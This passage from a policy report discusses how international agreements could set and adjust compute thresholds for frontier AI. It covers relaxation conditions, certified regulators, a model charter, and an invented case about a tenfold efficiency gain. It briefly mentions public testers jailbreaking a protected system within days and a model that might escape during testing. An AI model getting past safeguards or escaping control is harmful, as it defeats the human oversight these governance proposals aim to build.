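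The veto also protects the original limits, because neither government can raise them without the other. But the treaty's review conferences would take place only every three years. If research controls failed and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold between conferences.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Governments may be more willing to accept a strict limit if they know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most had only rules for individual countries to withdraw.

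Finke therefore proposes four standards for judging a "relaxation condition", which is a condition that allows the parties to raise a compute limit once they have met it:

- Accuracy is how well the condition reflects a real fall in danger, even when companies have a reason to satisfy it only on paper.
- Verifiability is how easily all the parties can tell whether they have met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to leave if its view of AI changes.
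- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke graded seven options against these standards.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
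| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new organisation writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No option scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The most accurate one, progress in safety, depends heavily on how testers measure it. In one example, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected AI system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a limit tied to the first result would have risen too soon.

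Finke recommends the last option. The compute limit would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken so far. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up its large groups of AI chips.

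The five-year deadline gives the most leverage to whichever government least wants the limit, because it can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, rejecting every condition would leave the limit in place.

Finke ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third. The long argument over the size of Soviet nuclear tests is a reason to rank verifiability higher, since a condition that nobody can check will probably lead to a dispute. But the basic idea is sound, because developers will see a technical body that can only tighten limits as an opponent, and the same experts could also work out when a limit has become unnecessary.

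### An IAEA for AI, or certified national regulators

Other proposals would let frontier development continue under supervision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposed agency would set safety standards for frontier training, monitor companies and data centres, and help poorer countries use AI.

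The agency would grow in stages. Government institutes would test models together, agree on standards at AI summits, begin to monitor compliance and only then try out inspections of data centres. The nuclear agency also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but 178 countries now belong to it. To encourage countries to join, Belfield would let them import the most advanced chips only if they had a certified system of regulation.

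Robert Trager and others have proposed an organisation that would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Certification is probably easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because a company's secrets stay with its own government. But two certified regulators could apply the same standard differently, as the government institutes found when they tested the same model. A certification body would therefore need shared definitions and test methods as much as an inspectorate would.

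In Scholefield and colleagues' own proposed treaty, a network of government AI institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

Leading Chinese and Western scientists endorsed a similar idea at a meeting in Venice in 2024. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that they called for an international body of national AI safety authorities and for "early-warning thresholds" that would trigger stricter checks before a model became dangerous. States could make market access depend on compliance. The meeting shows that experts from rival countries can agree on the outline of a technical body, but these scientists were not negotiating for their governments.

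Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute and concedes that the case for the agency would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly. A technical body's design therefore has to cope with such an improvement.

### Political openings in late 2026

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

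A technical body could organise those checks, but the negotiators would first have to define control, because someone who can switch a model off but cannot follow what it is doing has control in only one sense. They would also need to settle which incidents count and what makes a checker independent. Current safety methods are also weak. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in them and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

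The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact might therefore begin without a British regulator that could enforce its terms. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to join.

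Those two countries have begun talks of their own. In September the United States announced a joint dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The term could mean anything from a hotline to a ban. The incident channel could host a small technical group, which would first define an incident so that each side knew when to use the channel.

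National law offers another route. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, put evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Legislators would need to define risky training and decide how much stronger a model must be for the wait to apply. A technical body could propose both definitions, and a statute could give them legal force sooner than a treaty could, though only for developers the law could reach.

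### A model charter

The following charter is for an agreement with a council of nine governments, including the United States and China. It borrows its emergency power from Scher and colleagues and most of its other rules from arrangements in other fields.

1. Powers. No party lets a developer release a model that gives serious help with mass killing or with attacks on essential services, whatever the model's size. An annex sets thresholds for notice and testing, which also apply to models that developers have trained but not released. An expert panel can propose a tighter threshold, which takes effect after 90 days unless four council members object. A looser threshold needs six votes in favour. If waiting would be dangerous, two-thirds of the eligible panel members can tighten a threshold at once for 30 days. The council can keep that change in force with six votes, but the United States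 and China can each veto the extension. A veto does not stop an ordinary proposal.
2. Definitions. The annex gives every measured term a unit, a counting rule and a permitted error. The panel can add a new training method to the count if it publishes its evidence and reasons.
3. Tests. Two laboratories independent of the developer run secret tests and follow the same standard of elicitation. If the range of results includes the cut-off, limited duties apply while they test again.
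4. Reviews. Every six months the panel either proposes a change to each threshold or explains why none is needed. An accredited outside tester can start a review at any time.
5. Members. Fifteen experts have votes. None of them may work for a developer or own shares in one, and no more than three may work in the same country. Developers' engineers advise without voting. An ethics officer from outside the panel decides who must step aside.
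6. Rulings. Any party, developer or accredited tester can ask what a term means. The panel answers within 30 days and publishes the rule, but keeps dangerous details secret. Six council members can overturn a ruling.

Each choice has a reasonable alternative.

| Subject | Best alternative | When it would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | A veto for the United States and China over every change | Either country would otherwise refuse to join |
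| Definitions | The EU's counting rules, unchanged | Developers would otherwise have to calculate two totals |
| Tests | A safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that its model is safe and experts decide whether to accept it | Tests can no longer bring out what models can do |
| Reviews | A formula that lowers the compute threshold for a year at a time | The panel keeps missing its deadlines |
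| Members | A few voting seats for industry experts, with disclosure and recusal | Outsiders know too little about current training methods |
| Rulings | Private talks between governments, with five days to answer a question, as Scher and colleagues propose | The case depends on military secrets |

The rule on powers would be the hardest to negotiate. A single objection can delay a tighter threshold but not defeat it, much as one objection to the Novichok listing sent the proposal to a conference where no state had a veto. The United States or China might still reject any agreement in which the other seven governments could outvote it.

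The scientists who met in Venice would probably favour safety cases for the most advanced models, because they thought testing gave only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". A safety case can include evidence about the model's design and the company's procedures as well as test scores. But the developer writes it, so the experts who judge it need enough access to notice what the developer has left out.

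Six months between reviews is a compromise. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include one for governments to meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold and another to revise it as often as every couple of months.

### An invented case: a tenfold gain in efficiency

This case is invented. The annex sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the panel before starting a training run above the threshold, and two laboratories must test the model before release. One test measures whether the model can break into hospital networks, and the cut-off is success on half the tasks. The parties chose the compute threshold because models trained with existing methods reach that cut-off at about 10^25 FLOP.

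A small company then publishes a more efficient method. An accredited laboratory tests a model that the company trained with only 10^24 FLOP, and the model succeeds on 108 of 200 tasks, or 54%. The 95% range runs from about 47% to 61%, which includes the cut-off, so the result is inconclusive. A second laboratory uses 200 different tasks and records 116 successes. Across both tests, the model succeeded on 224 of 400 tasks, or 56%, and the 95% range of about 51% to 61% is now entirely above the cut-off.

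The panel still has to check whether the method explains the result, since the company might have had unusually good data. Researchers train three pairs of small models on the same data, using the old method for one model in each pair and the new method for the other. To reach the same score, the old method needs 8, 10 and 13 times as much compute as the new one. The average is about 10, so 10^24 FLOP can now do what used to take 10^25. The company's own model is direct evidence of the gain at 10^24 FLOP, which matters because gains measured on small models sometimes shrink at larger scale.

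All this takes two weeks. Before the panel votes, the ethics officer checks the fifteen members for conflicts of interest and excludes three. One runs a laboratory that gets free computing from a developer, one is married to a developer's employee, and one is negotiating for a job at a developer. The other twelve vote nine to three for an emergency change, which needs eight votes to pass.

The recusals decide the outcome, because if the three excluded members had stayed and voted against the change, it would have had nine votes out of fifteen, one short of two-thirds. Developers complain that the ethics officer removed their sympathisers. The officer can reply that the exclusions came before the vote and followed published rules. That is a good answer only if the officer also excludes people whose ties would favour a stricter limit.

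On day 0 the threshold falls to 10^24 FLOP. The panel also submits the same change as an ordinary proposal, which will take effect on day 90 unless four governments object.

One developer now has to report a planned run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP that uses the new method. Another plans a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, and objects that its model will be no more dangerous than it would have been a month earlier. The objection is fair, so the panel exempts runs whose developers can show inspectors that they use only older methods.

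The panel could instead have kept the threshold at 10^25 and counted each operation under the new method as ten, much as the ozone treaty gives more weight to more harmful chemicals. The second developer would then not have needed to apply for an exemption. But inspectors would have had to identify the method behind every large training run, including runs by developers with a reason to hide it.

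The council votes on day 30. If seven governments support the change and neither the United States nor China vetoes it, the threshold stays at 10^24. At the next six-monthly review, the panel will have results from larger models. If the gain is threefold at that scale, the panel can propose raising the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24, which will need six votes.

Now suppose one of the two countries vetoes the extension because its leading developer has a large run scheduled. The threshold returns to 10^25. The general ban on releasing dangerous models still applies, but developers no longer have to report runs between 10^24 and 10^25 in advance.

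The gap lasts 60 days, and a developer with 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could finish a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Thieves could steal the model, or it could escape during testing, before anyone outside the company knew it existed. The other governments could reduce the incentive to hurry by applying the lower threshold at once to any model sold in their own markets.

The ordinary proposal takes effect on day 90 if fewer than four governments have objected. It also covers still-unreleased models trained during the gap. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the vetoing country could block the ordinary proposal too, so the old threshold would remain until that country changed its mind.

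### The same case with a yearly advisory panel

Suppose the agreement had only a panel that reports every January and cannot change anything. The first laboratory finishes its test in February, so the panel's next report is 11 months away. Governments then take four months to agree on the new threshold, which is quick for a treaty.

If five developers adopt the method and each trains two models a year between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, about a dozen models will fall outside the notice requirement in those 15 months. The new threshold may also be out of date by the time it takes effect, because the same capability will then need only about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency keeps improving threefold a year.

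| | Charter, council approves | Charter, one veto | Yearly advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold first applies | Two weeks after the first test | Two weeks after the first test | About 15 months after the first test |
| Later gap | None | 60 days | Not applicable |
| Who can stop the change for good? | Four governments, on the ordinary proposal | Four governments, on the ordinary proposal | Any government whose consent the agreement requires |

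An advisory panel could act before January by publishing a special brief, like the one the UN panel published within months of the break-in at Hugging Face. Some developers might respond voluntarily, but no new duty would stop those that wanted to train quickly.

Waiting would be the better choice if the tenfold gain proved to be a mistake. The advisory panel would have almost a year to discover the error, while the charter's panel would already have imposed extra work on several developers. But the emergency change requires only notice and tests, and it expires after 30 days unless the council confirms it. Early warning seems worth the risk of a short false alarm.

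### Signs that a technical body is failing

A technical body can keep meeting and publishing long after it stops being useful. Outsiders can count some signs of trouble, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews are overdue | The panel is waiting for an important test result | See whether it has published a new date and kept to it |
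| Exemptions outnumber rulings | The original rule was too broad | See whether the same few developers receive most of them |
| Every model passes the safety tests | Developers have made their models safer | Test a model already known to be dangerous |
| Governments routinely ignore the advice | They accept the evidence but tolerate more risk | See whether they publish their reasons |

Missed deadlines are common even in prominent agreements. Parties to the Paris climate agreement had to submit new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, as Finke notes. Delay does more damage when the technology moves quickly. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute threshold that was right when a review was due will be about 1.7 times too high six months later.

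Exemptions are more worrying if they grow over time. US exemptions for methyl bromide started large but shrank to almost nothing, so the phase-out still worked. If an AI panel exempted ten training runs in its first year and forty in its third, developers would have good reason to treat the threshold as negotiable.

If every model passes a safety test, the test itself should be checked on a model whose correct result is known. Testers could take a model that has already shown the dangerous capability, remove its safeguards and run it through the test without telling the graders. If the graders clear that model too, the test is too easy to pass or the testers are not getting the model's best performance.

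Ignored advice is the easiest problem to see, as the tuna quotas showed. But it can also be a bad sign if governments adopt every proposal, because the panel may be proposing only what they already want. Comparing the panel's early drafts with its final proposals would help show whether it weakened its findings before governments voted.
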